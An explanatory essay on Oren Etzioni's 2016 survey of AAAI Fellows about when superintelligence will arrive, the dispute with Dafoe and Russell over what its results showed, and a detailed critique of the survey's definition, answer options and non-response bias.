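# Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows on superintelligence and the dispute over what it showed

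## The survey, the article and the reply

In a one-question survey in March 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked AAAI Fellows, who are some of the most senior people in AI research, when we will achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, two thirds chose "in more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". That September Etzioni reported the result in *MIT Technology Review* and concluded that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Six weeks later the magazine published a reply by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had answered the survey. They argued that Etzioni had designed the survey badly and then misread the results.

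Nobody in the exchange disputed the percentages. The quarrel was over how much eighty answers to a question about dates can reveal about danger.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the earlier poll

Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, and a longtime professor of computer science at the University of Washington. He launched the institute with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in January 2014 and ran it until September 2022, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

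Etzioni thought the talk of superhuman machines went far beyond what machines could do. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test from New York State. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reported that 8,000 teams entered and that none got above 60 percent, on the multiple-choice questions alone. Etzioni believed that a program can beat people at Go or at recognising speech and still come nowhere near them across a broad range of tasks. He told Carmichael that the long-term worry was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but he objected to the sense of urgency.

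He thought much of that urgency came from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who led the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom compared humanity, faced with machines that might rapidly build still cleverer machines, to "small children playing with a bomb". The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it, as BioEdge noted in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a news item about Etzioni's survey. Bostrom was writing about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. His argument is based on how a superintelligence might behave, and he wrote that it did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

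The book does cite expert opinion on dates, though. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote Etzioni's complaint that surveys of researchers' opinions were Bostrom's "main source of data on the advent of human-level intelligence". The relevant survey is the Müller–Bostrom poll, a questionnaire that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in the book. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that about 550 people in four groups received it and 170 replied, and that the median reply gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most human professions would exist by around 2040 to 2050.

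The mix of respondents makes it easy to see why a critic would want another sample. Of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, 115, or about two thirds, came from people who had chosen to attend meetings on the foundations or future of AI. Forty-three of them had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised, and 72 had attended two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Müller and Bostrom describe the first group as often critical of large claims for easy progress, and the second as committed to the pursuit of general AI. Another 26 replies came from members of a Greek AI association, and only 29 came from TOP100, their name for the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Etzioni instead surveyed AAAI Fellows, whom the profession had selected for their research.

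### One question to 193 Fellows

Etzioni surveyed the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society. AAAI began the fellowship programme in 1990 to honour people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of existing Fellows generally selects five to ten a year. Russell became a Fellow in 1997 and Etzioni in 2003.

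Researchers usually become AAAI Fellows late in their careers. AAAI lists roughly 275 people elected between 1990 and 2016, not counting Fellows who appear only in its memorial list, and about half of them were elected in the first five years. Geoffrey Hinton was in the first class. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the other two researchers most often credited with the rise of deep learning, became Fellows only in 2020, so neither could have received the question. Most of the Fellows in 2016 had made their names before neural networks came to dominate the field, and it is debatable whether that made them better or worse judges of superintelligence.

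AAAI sent out the survey on Etzioni's behalf, and it was anonymous. These details come from *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary of Etzioni's article by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. (Carmichael writes that Etzioni polled the experts "this summer", but AI Impacts worked from the article and is the better guide to the date.) The survey went to 193 Fellows, well short of all those living. It is unclear how AAAI arrived at that number. It keeps an "active list" of Fellows who are also current members, and the 193 may have been that list as it stood in 2016.

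The survey had one question. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, named Bostrom as its source, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 193 Fellows surveyed, 80 replied, a response rate of 41 percent.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
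| Never | 25% | 20 |

The head counts are calculated from the percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of people. They help because the percentages make the groups sound larger than they were. Six people expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041, and if any one of them had changed their mind, the figure would have moved by more than a percentage point.

AI Impacts thinks that respondents picked one of four options, but allows that they may have entered numbers that Etzioni then grouped. The first is much more likely. Russell reports that he answered "more than 25 years", in those words, and BioEdge quotes a respondent who seems to be reacting to a set of fixed options: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

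### The article and its two headlines

Etzioni's article appeared on 20 September 2016. It combined the last two rows of the table into one group, 74 of the 80 respondents (92.5 percent), for whom superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Etzioni used "foreseeable horizon" to mean the period about which anyone can make useful predictions, and he considered 25 years to be outside it. He then discussed whether superintelligence was a threat, which he had not asked the Fellows about.

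Dafoe and Russell cite the article's headline as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The subtitle said, in effect, that if you ask "the people who should really know", you will find that "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". It also criticized Bostrom's earlier poll by implying that he had asked other people.

When AI Impacts consulted the article in November 2019, it recorded a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The web address it recorded still contains the wording of the blunter headline, so the milder one probably came later, but AI Impacts gave no date or reason for the change. The milder headline drops the claim that AI is not a threat, but it still describes experts' views of the threat, and the survey had collected only their views on timing.

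Other outlets accepted the article's claims. BioEdge asked in its headline what the experts think of malign superintelligence and answered "Not much" in the line below. Carmichael, who had interviewed Etzioni, put "Step 1: Chill" at the top of his piece.

Etzioni's article, published seven weeks before the American presidential election, also included some of the Fellows' remarks, and one caused trouble. An anonymous Fellow called Bostrom a professional scaremonger who sees existential threats everywhere, and added, "I am tempted to refer to him as the 'Donald Trump' of AI."

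### Dafoe and Russell's rebuttal

Dafoe and Russell's rebuttal came out on 2 November 2016. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had taken the survey and then found his answer counted towards a conclusion he rejects. Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned the affiliation when it announced the piece. He later became director of the institute's Center for the Governance of AI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also names him as a collaborator on a poll of machine learning researchers that the group ran that year. AI Impacts, which keeps the fullest public summary of Etzioni's survey, had therefore worked with one of his critics. There is no sign that this biased the summary, whose figures agree with the ones Carmichael printed in 2016 after talking to Etzioni.

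Dafoe and Russell argued that the survey was poorly designed and that Etzioni had misread its results. He asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and even a worried researcher could be expected to choose "more than 25 years" from the answers he offered. Etzioni took that choice to mean that the respondent saw no threat, but Russell had chosen it himself and did see one.

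They also pointed out that the Müller–Bostrom poll had gone to the most cited researchers in the field and had asked them about bad outcomes as well as dates, so the subtitle was the reverse of the truth. They published a longer analysis in which they found the two surveys' results consistent. They accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom "under the pretext of disputing his survey results" and said it distracted readers from the book's argument.

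Etzioni's response has the same date, and the editors printed it below the rebuttal. He wrote that he should not have quoted the Fellow who compared Bostrom to Trump, and that he had not meant to endorse the comparison. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

In the rest of the response, Etzioni claims that he and his critics agreed "on three critical matters". One was that everybody should refrain from ad hominem attacks, which was a reasonable point given what they had just accused him of. Another was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, though a White House report on AI had since somewhat eased his worry about this. Dafoe and Russell had indeed blamed the media for the idea that the danger lies in machines that spontaneously become conscious and malevolent. The third was that scientists should assess statements about the risk of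 AI on the basis of data, and Etzioni said his article had "offered unique data on this topic". Agreement on this is harder to find in anything his critics wrote, because they disputed whether the article had offered any data on that topic.

Etzioni acknowledged that the two sides differed "on many of the details" and added that time would tell. He did not answer the objections to the survey. He did not explain why it had no question about threat, defend the last dated option, which covered every year from 2041 onward, or respond to Russell's complaint that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer. The Future of Humanity Institute called the response constructive, which is a fair description of the apology.

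Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, discussed the episode in 2018 when he examined whether doubt about superintelligence had become a political tool, as doubt about the link between smoking and cancer had for the tobacco industry. He concluded that it mostly had not, at least not yet, because sceptics of superintelligence were generally not attacking the scholars who worried about it. Baum treated the Trump quotation as the exception, but he thought even this supported his point because Etzioni had apologised. Baum noted that people who attack a scientist's character in the most heated campaigns of politicised doubt do not apologise.

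## The definition of superintelligence put to the Fellows

Etzioni's question, citing Bostrom's book, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It named three abilities that this had to cover: creativity in science, "general wisdom" and social skills. The question gave the Fellows no further explanation, so their answers depend on how they interpreted this fairly loose wording.

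### A sentence from 1998

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave the definition word for word sixteen years before the book came out, so the book is probably not its source.

In the book's second chapter, Bostrom instead suggests, tentatively, that an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Müller and Bostrom quote. Elsewhere in the book he describes intellects that far outdo "the best current human minds" in a wide range of "very general cognitive domains". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes this version in a lecture and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague (Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The Fellows saw neither of these definitions, though the 1998 sentence may also appear in the book, perhaps in a note.

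The mix-up may have come from Wikipedia. In February 2016, a month before the survey, the blogger intuitivefred888 (2016) posted a copy of Wikipedia's article on superintelligence, which gave the 1998 sentence as Bostrom's definition. A reader of the article could easily have assumed that the sentence came from the book that made Bostrom famous. This is only a guess, as there is no record of where Etzioni found the sentence.

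The error does not misrepresent Bostrom much, since he has reworded the definition several times without changing the basic idea. In a 2009 contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?*, he still wrote of an intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains". But the Fellows did not see the passage that follows the definition in the essay, where Bostrom explains that the intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and that it need not be conscious. Etzioni's question mentioned neither machines nor consciousness. A Fellow who believed that real intelligence requires consciousness, and that no machine will ever be conscious, might have answered "never" to the definition alone but given a date if the explanation had been included.

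In the essay, Bostrom also made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In Etzioni's survey, that forecast would have counted as "10–25 years", the answer six Fellows gave.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The phrase "much smarter" doesn't specify how much smarter a machine must be. One possible standard comes from *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. He calls a machine weakly superhuman in a domain if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin. He reserves "superintelligence" for machines that are strongly superhuman in all cognitive domains, except those where perfect play is already possible, such as tic-tac-toe. "Much smarter" seems to set a similar standard. A machine slightly better at physics than the best living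 physicist would not meet it, though it would matter a great deal to physics.

Some critics object to the word "smarter" itself. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of short-term memory, so by Kelly's argument humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees still depend on humans to let them survive. This is a good reply when one mind is ahead of another in almost every respect, but it helps less with a machine that is far ahead in some respects and far behind in others. A Fellow could reasonably have been unsure whether to call such a machine smarter.

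"The best human brains" could mean the cleverest all-round people or the champion in each field. If it means the champions, the machine has to outdo the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation, which no human has come close to doing. Either way, the comparison is with individual brains. In the 1998 essay, Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from the definition because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book does include a collective form, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group. It is one of three forms of superintelligence he discusses, and consists of many smaller intellects working together.

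"Practically every field" allows for exceptions but leaves open how many. This is weaker than the definition that the mathematician I. J. Good gave in 1965, quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It is also unclear what counts as a field. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, from the same series of notes, lists questions about "human-level" AI that also apply here, including whether the machine has to be good at anything a person can be paid for or only at mental tasks, and whether mental tasks include daydreaming.

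The phrase "practically every field" rules out machines that excel at only one thing. Bostrom's book lists games in which programs were already superhuman, including chess, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought that Go programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. In March 2016, the month of the survey, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. None of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years.

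The three named abilities make the definition stricter, because it allows exceptions in other fields but not in these. They also include some of the hardest abilities to measure. A panel of scientists could perhaps agree that a machine's discoveries were better than theirs, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent test for general wisdom.

The term "general wisdom" causes another problem. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, Bostrom describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He also says that his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a more intelligent society is a wiser one. One of the best-known disasters in the book involves a machine that uses up the earth's resources to make paper clips. Such a machine might be better than any human at engineering and strategy, but few people would call it wise.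 A Fellow who took "general wisdom" in its everyday sense was therefore estimating when a machine with good judgement would arrive, and a dangerous machine without it could arrive much sooner.

### Three definitions and two machines

The Müller–Bostrom poll defined superintelligence as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Two imaginary machines help show how far this differs from the survey's definition and from the one in the book. The first outdoes every living scientist at science and other solitary intellectual work, but is hopeless with people. The second is better than a typical worker at every job, but worse than the best workers.

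| Definition | Brilliant but socially inept | Better than typical workers, worse than the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows survey (the 1998 sentence) | No | No |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, chapter 2 | Probably not | Unclear |
| Müller–Bostrom poll | Possibly | No |

The socially inept machine fails the survey's definition, which lists social skills. Someone could argue that it still meets the book's definition, because social skill is one domain and "virtually all" leaves room for one exception. I find that unconvincing, because social skill matters in many other domains, from teaching to politics.

 

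Under the poll's definition, a machine without social skills could still qualify if it greatly surpassed every human in more than half of all professions, even if humans remained better at nursing and sales. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have specified what "most" meant, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. The choice matters because many people work in jobs that consist largely of dealing with other people.

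A machine that beats only typical workers would not meet the survey's definition, which compares it with "the best human brains", or the poll's, which compares it with "every human". (The questionnaire form has "any human", which most readers would take the same way.) The definition in the book's second chapter compares the machine only with "humans", so a machine far enough ahead of ordinary people might qualify. Bostrom probably did not intend this, since he refers to "the best current human minds" later in the book.

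This machine does meet the poll's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom asked for dates for HLMI, then asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty. Their respondents could give an early date for a machine that does most people's jobs and still be doubtful about anything more capable. The same machine did not count as superintelligence in Etzioni's survey. His definition was the most demanding of the three, so a Fellow who took it literally had reason to give a later date.

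### Bostrom's name in the question

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", that would associate their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. "Artificial intelligence" was also on their list of terms to avoid, but it appeared in the questionnaire's title.

Müller and Bostrom both signed their survey invitation. It told the TOP100 authors that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, so they had read the words "Superintelligence" and "Dangers" before the first question. But Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the TOP100 and Greek groups had never heard of them. By the time of Etzioni's survey in March 2016, this was no longer a safe assumption about Bostrom. His book had been a bestseller, and The New Yorker had published a long profile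 of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), four months earlier.

Bostrom's name could provoke strong reactions among AI researchers. Wilks called his book "much more akin to science fiction" than to a technical or philosophical study, and complained of his "boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi". The Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump was plainly reacting to him as well as to the idea of superintelligence. A Fellow who felt this way might have chosen a late date, or "never", partly to express disapproval. Others may have ignored the survey. A Fellow who admired the book, or was impressed that an Oxford professor had written it, might instead have taken the prospect more seriously and given an earlier date.

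Leaving out the name would not have satisfied everyone. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire despite its careful wording, telling them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased".

The survey cannot show whether Bostrom's name in the question affected the answers, because every Fellow received the same wording. Etzioni could have tested this by sending half of them a version without the name, but 80 replies would have been enough to detect only a large effect. With 40 replies to each version, and about a quarter of respondents choosing "never", the two groups would have had to differ by roughly 19 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts took framing seriously enough to ask about human-level AI in three different ways in its own 2016 survey.

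### "We will achieve"

Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had set a similar condition about global catastrophe in their 2011 survey. Such a condition lets respondents concentrate on how hard the technical problem is.

Etzioni set no such condition, so a Fellow who took the question literally also had to forecast events that could disrupt the research. Suppose a Fellow thought researchers could build a superintelligence by 2040 if nothing got in their way, but also thought a major war or a ban on the research was more likely than not. That Fellow could sensibly have answered "more than 25 years" or "never", and the answer would have been indistinguishable from that of someone who thought the technical problem was very hard. If leaving out the condition had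 any effect, it should therefore have made the Fellows' answers later.

The phrasing may have had the opposite effect, leading some doubtful Fellows to give a date even though "never" was an option. Asking when "we will achieve" something suggests that we will, and "achieve" makes it sound like a goal the field is working towards. Some Fellows may also have assumed the missing condition, as people often do with questions about the future, and considered only the technical problem. Etzioni did not ask what they had assumed, so their answers can't be used to separate doubts about the technology from doubts about whether conditions in the world would allow people to build it.

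## What a choice among four answers can show

Even if all the Fellows had understood the question the same way, their answers would have told Etzioni little about how likely they thought superintelligence was by any particular date. People usually give an uncertain event some chance of happening soon, some chance of happening later and some chance of never happening. Etzioni let each Fellow choose only one period and did not ask how sure they were.

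### Different beliefs, same chart

Suppose 80 Fellows each give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in the next 10 years, a 25% chance in the 15 years after that, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. If they all choose the most likely option, the results will show 100% for "more than 25 years" and 0% for the next 25 years, even though every Fellow gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving in that period.

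Now imagine 80 Fellows who are almost certain that superintelligence will come, but not soon. They produce exactly the same chart.

| | Uncertain Fellows | Confident Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each gives to arrival within 25 years | 30% | 1% |
| Chance each gives to a later arrival | 50% | 98% |
| Chance each gives to "never" | 20% | 1% |
| Share who tick a date within 25 years | 0% | 0% |
| Share who tick "more than 25 years" | 100% | 100% |

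In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989), the economist Charles Manski worked out how much a single answer of this kind can reveal. He looked at yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether a school leaver expects to have a job next October. He assumed the best case, in which people know their true chances and name the more likely outcome. Even then, a "yes" means only that the chance is at least 50%. If everyone has a 51% chance of having a job, everyone says yes, and about half of them turn out to be wrong even though they made no mistake. He noted that the same reasoning applies when people forecast events outside their control, as when economists predict whether unemployment will rise.

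Manski's range can be applied to the Fellows by treating the survey as a yes-or-no question about whether superintelligence will arrive within 25 years. Suppose each Fellow chose the answer that seemed more likely. The six who chose "10–25 years" then gave arrival within 25 years a chance of at least 50%, and the other 74 gave it at most 50%. The average probability across all 80 could be as low as 4%, if the six were at 50% and everyone else was at zero, or as high as 54%, if the six were certain and everyone else was at 50%. Both extremes are far-fetched, but the answers do not show where the average fell between them. Surveying more people would not narrow the range, because it is always 50 points wide for a yes-or-no question.

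The range is wider still if the Fellows ticked the likeliest of the four options, because Etzioni split the next 25 years into two options. A Fellow who gave 30% to the next 10 years, 30% to the following 15 and 40% to later dates would tick "more than 25 years", despite giving superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within 25 years. This possibility raises the upper limit on the Fellows' average probability of arrival within 25 years from 54% to 69%. It probably matters little, since few AI researchers in 2016 would have given anything like 30% to the next 10 years.

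### No rule for choosing an answer

Etzioni did not tell the Fellows whether to choose the most likely period, the period containing their median date (the date by which they thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving), or something else. These rules can give different answers. For example, a Fellow might see a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving in the next 10 years, 42% in the following 15, 43% later than that and 5% never. The most likely period would be "more than 25 years", but the median date would fall in "10–25 years" because the first two periods add up to 52%.

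The same thing can happen between the last two options. A Fellow who gives 15% to the next 25 years, 40% to later dates and 45% to "never" would tick "never" under the first rule and "more than 25 years" under the second. An average date would not solve the problem. No number can stand for "never", so Müller and Bostrom had to leave the "never" responses out of their averages.

Some Fellows may have used a different rule, such as the date by which they would be confident that superintelligence had arrived. A cautious scientist might well interpret "when" this way and so give a later date. Others may have thought of the earliest date they considered realistic. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the field's fiftieth anniversary, removed some of this doubt by asking their audience for "the earliest" that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human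 intelligence.

Manski found mixed evidence that people choose the outcome they think is most likely. He used a study that recorded what Americans who had left high school in 1972 expected to be doing in October 1974, and what they then did. Their answers about work fitted the assumption that they chose the most likely outcome. Of the men who expected to have a job, 80% had one, compared with 42% of those who did not expect to. But only about 16% of the people who expected to take vocational courses took them, when at least 50% should have. They may have misjudged their chances, or not used "expect" to mean "more likely than not". AAAI Fellows are presumably better at handling uncertainty than school leavers, but they could not have worked out from that skill which rule for choosing an answer Etzioni had in mind.

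Asking for probabilities avoids the problem, and surveys had done it before. Manski and Molinari write that economists have increasingly asked people for the percent chance of future events since the early 1990s, and the Müller–Bostrom poll asked for the dates by which an event would reach given probabilities. According to Manski, survey researchers in the 1980s avoided such questions because they thought people could not answer them sensibly. He was not sure they had any evidence for this, and the concern seems unlikely to apply to Fellows of an AI society.

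The answers still show that few Fellows were confident of an early arrival, and Etzioni was entitled to report that. If most had been fairly sure of superintelligence by 2041, far more than six would have chosen one of the first two options. But the chart cannot show how many of the other 74 thought an early arrival was a serious possibility.

### The option with no upper end

The third option, "more than 25 years", is the most popular and the least precise. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 26 years and one who expected it in 500 would both have chosen it. The Fellow quoted by BioEdge who thought it would take "centuries" presumably chose it too, but had to add a comment to give that estimate. In the chart, that answer looks the same as Russell's.

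This also makes a median date impossible to calculate. If the 80 replies are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" at the end, the middle falls among the 54 that chose "more than 25 years". The median is therefore some time after early 2041, but it could be 2045 or 2400.

Earlier polls also had an open-ended option, but it began further in the future. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, his last category was more than 50 years. The Dartmouth organisers offered both "between 26 and 50 years" and "more than 50 years". Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, report that 14 people chose the first and 50 the second. All 64 would have been in the same category in Etzioni's survey. The Dartmouth poll asked a different question ten years earlier, so the Fellows might have divided differently, but its results show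 how much detail one extra option can add.

Etzioni's survey grouped all dates more than 25 years away into a single answer. An option ending at 50 or 100 years would have been especially useful to him, because he had told Carmichael that the long-term worry was reasonable to think about on that scale. He could then have reported how many Fellows expected superintelligence within that period.

All of this assumes that the Fellows chose from fixed options, which AI Impacts thinks is likely but not certain. Russell's report that he answered "more than 25 years" supports this but does not prove it, because he could have typed "40" and, writing after the results came out, described his answer by the category it was put in. But Dafoe and Russell also complain that Etzioni designed a survey in which people "could be expected to choose" that answer, which makes much more sense if it was on the form.

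If the Fellows did enter numbers, Etzioni had their dates and lost the detail only when he grouped them. He could have calculated a median and separated the Fellows whose dates were decades away from those whose dates were centuries away. But a single year from each Fellow would not have shown how much probability they gave to earlier dates, so the problem illustrated by the imaginary Fellows in the table would remain.

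### The 113 Fellows who did not reply

The percentages describe the 80 Fellows who replied, and 113 did not. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how to calculate the possible effect of missing replies when a pollster knows nothing about the people who did not answer. For the Fellows who would have answered "never", the calculation is:

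Share of all 193 = (0.25 × 0.415) + (*q* × 0.585)

Here 0.415 is the proportion of Fellows who replied, 0.585 is the proportion who did not, and *q* is the unknown share of non-respondents who would have said "never". The share of all Fellows who would have said "never" ranges from 10%, if no non-respondents would have, to 69%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives the limits for the other answers.

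| Answer | Share of the 80 replies | Lowest possible share of the 193 | Highest possible share of the 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7.5% | 3% | 62% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 28% | 87% |
| Never | 25% | 10% | 69% |

The limits are always about 59 percentage points apart, which is the proportion of Fellows who did not reply. Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint because it minimizes the largest possible error. For "never", that would be 40%, give or take 29 points. The wide margin shows how little the replies alone can guarantee, and 40% is not a serious estimate of what the Fellows thought.

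Pollsters normally report a much smaller figure, the margin of sampling error, which assumes that the people who replied were a random sample. For the 25% who said "never", the usual formula gives a margin of about 9.5 points either way. Adjusting for the group's small size, with 80 of 193 replying, reduces the margin to about 7 points. If the 80 were a random sample, the share among all 193 was probably between 18% and 32%.

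Neither the limits nor the margin shows how far the 25% was from the true figure for all Fellows. The limits of 10% and 69% allow for all the non-respondents giving the same answer, which is unlikely. The 7-point margin assumes that non-respondents would have answered much like respondents, but the Fellows chose whether to reply, so the two groups may have differed.

The important error here is non-response bias, which arises when people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter from a review of American social surveys, explains that it depends on how many people fail to answer and how different they are. If 40% of the Fellows who did not answer would have said "never", the share among all 193 would be 34%, which is 9 points above the published figure. If only 10% of them would have, the share would be 16%, which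 is 9 points below it.

A low response rate does not always lead to a large bias. The National Research Council cites a review of 59 studies that found little connection between the two. A later review of 69 papers did find one, as Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025) note in *Against All Odds*. In their own analysis of 776 European surveys, response rates fell over two decades without an increase in bias. This is reassuring for large public surveys, but less so for Etzioni's. They measured bias using respondents' sex, which is unlikely to have much to do with how people feel about a survey's topic.

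The greater danger is that people's views on the topic affect whether they reply. The National Research Council gives the example of volunteers, who are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate how common volunteering is, even after adjusting for age or sex. A Fellow's opinion of superintelligence could easily have had a similar effect. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the whole idea was confused would not bother to answer, and they described Hubert Dreyfus's refusal as "characteristic". If Fellows behaved this way, Etzioni's survey undercounted the sceptics. But ticking "never" takes a few seconds, and Fellows who were tired of reading about killer robots might have welcomed the chance to do so, in which case the survey would have overcounted the sceptics.

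Müller and Bostrom checked their own poll for non-response bias by picking 17 members of TOP100 who had not replied and pressing them by personal email to answer. Two did, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the numbers were too small for any confidence. The 15 who still did not answer may have been more sceptical than the two who did.

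There is no record of a similar check on the Fellows survey. American government agencies have to analyse non-response bias when they expect fewer than 80% of people to answer a survey. Etzioni did not have to, but he could easily have asked the Fellows when they were elected and compared their answers with the election years AAAI publishes. That would have shown whether earlier-elected or newer Fellows were more likely to reply.

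One of the safer conclusions is that most of the 193 Fellows would not have chosen a date within 25 years. For a majority to have done so, 91 of the 113 who did not reply, or about four in five, would have had to choose such a date, compared with 6 of the 80 who replied. It is hard to think of a reason for so large a difference. The 25% for "never" is much less secure, because a moderate difference between the two groups would move it by 10 points.

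### The advantages of a short survey

Etzioni's question took moments to answer, which is an advantage when the respondents are busy and eminent. Müller and Bostrom also tried to keep their questionnaire short to get more replies, with four main questions and three about the respondents themselves. Only 29% of their TOP100 group answered, compared with 41% of the Fellows.

The length of the survey may not be the only reason for the difference in response rates, since knowing the sender also seems to help a lot. The Fellows received their invitation from their own society, while most of TOP100 had probably never heard of the two philosophers writing to them. In the philosophers' poll, 65% of the people who had attended the Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence responded, and they got the same questionnaire as everyone else.

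Other surveys have had lower response rates than Etzioni's. The blog Slate Star Codex reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for AI Impacts' 2016 survey responded, or about 22%. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 national election poll in which the pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, fewer than 2%. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points.

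AI Impacts has since taken more care in recruiting respondents and testing questions. According to its *FAQ* on survey methods, it pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the topic vague in the invitation, so that people's views on the topic have less influence on whether they take part. It also asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer. A few such tests of Etzioni's question would probably have shown that Fellows did not know which date to give.

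Most of this takes money and time, and Etzioni was writing a short magazine article. But he could have learned much more while still asking only one question. If he had asked the Fellows for the percent chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2041, he would have known how many of them thought the chance was 1% and how many thought it was 30%.

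## The quarter who answered "never"

Percentages would have been less useful for explaining why 20 Fellows answered "never". Two people can both put the chance of superintelligence near zero, one because he thinks no machine could achieve it and the other because she expects a nuclear war first. Etzioni would have had to ask for their reasons to tell them apart.

Comments from the Müller–Bostrom poll suggest some possible reasons. Respondents could add a comment at the end, and these are collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the poll's website. They are about HLMI, an easier target than superintelligence, and only one person, Mark Bishop, mentions having answered "never". The comments illustrate what a Fellow might have meant, but they can't be used to estimate how many Fellows meant it.

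### What "never" could mean

Bishop thought HLMI was beyond any computer program. He accepted that machines might match people in narrow, well-specified jobs, but argued that combining such machines would not produce one that could do most jobs. That would take an overall understanding that he could not "seriously envisage" an algorithm having. A Fellow who answered "never" for this sort of reason believed there would be no superintelligence to fear, and this reading of the answer best fits Etzioni's conclusion.

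It is also a bold claim, because it has to hold for every machine anyone ever builds. C. D. Spyropoulos, another respondent, did not believe digital machines could combine many different human abilities, but he thought biological computers might. He could not tell whether the results would be extremely good or extremely bad. "It rather frightens me," he wrote. A Fellow with the same views could have ticked "never" with digital computers in mind and still have been frightened of biological ones.

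Other Fellows may have thought superintelligence was possible but too hard for people ever to work out. In that case, safety depends on the problem staying hard, and there might be little warning if it did not. Robert Wenzel, who had been going to conferences since the 1990s, told Müller and Bostrom that he saw no significant progress towards general AI. He also thought somebody, probably an outsider, might create it more or less by accident.

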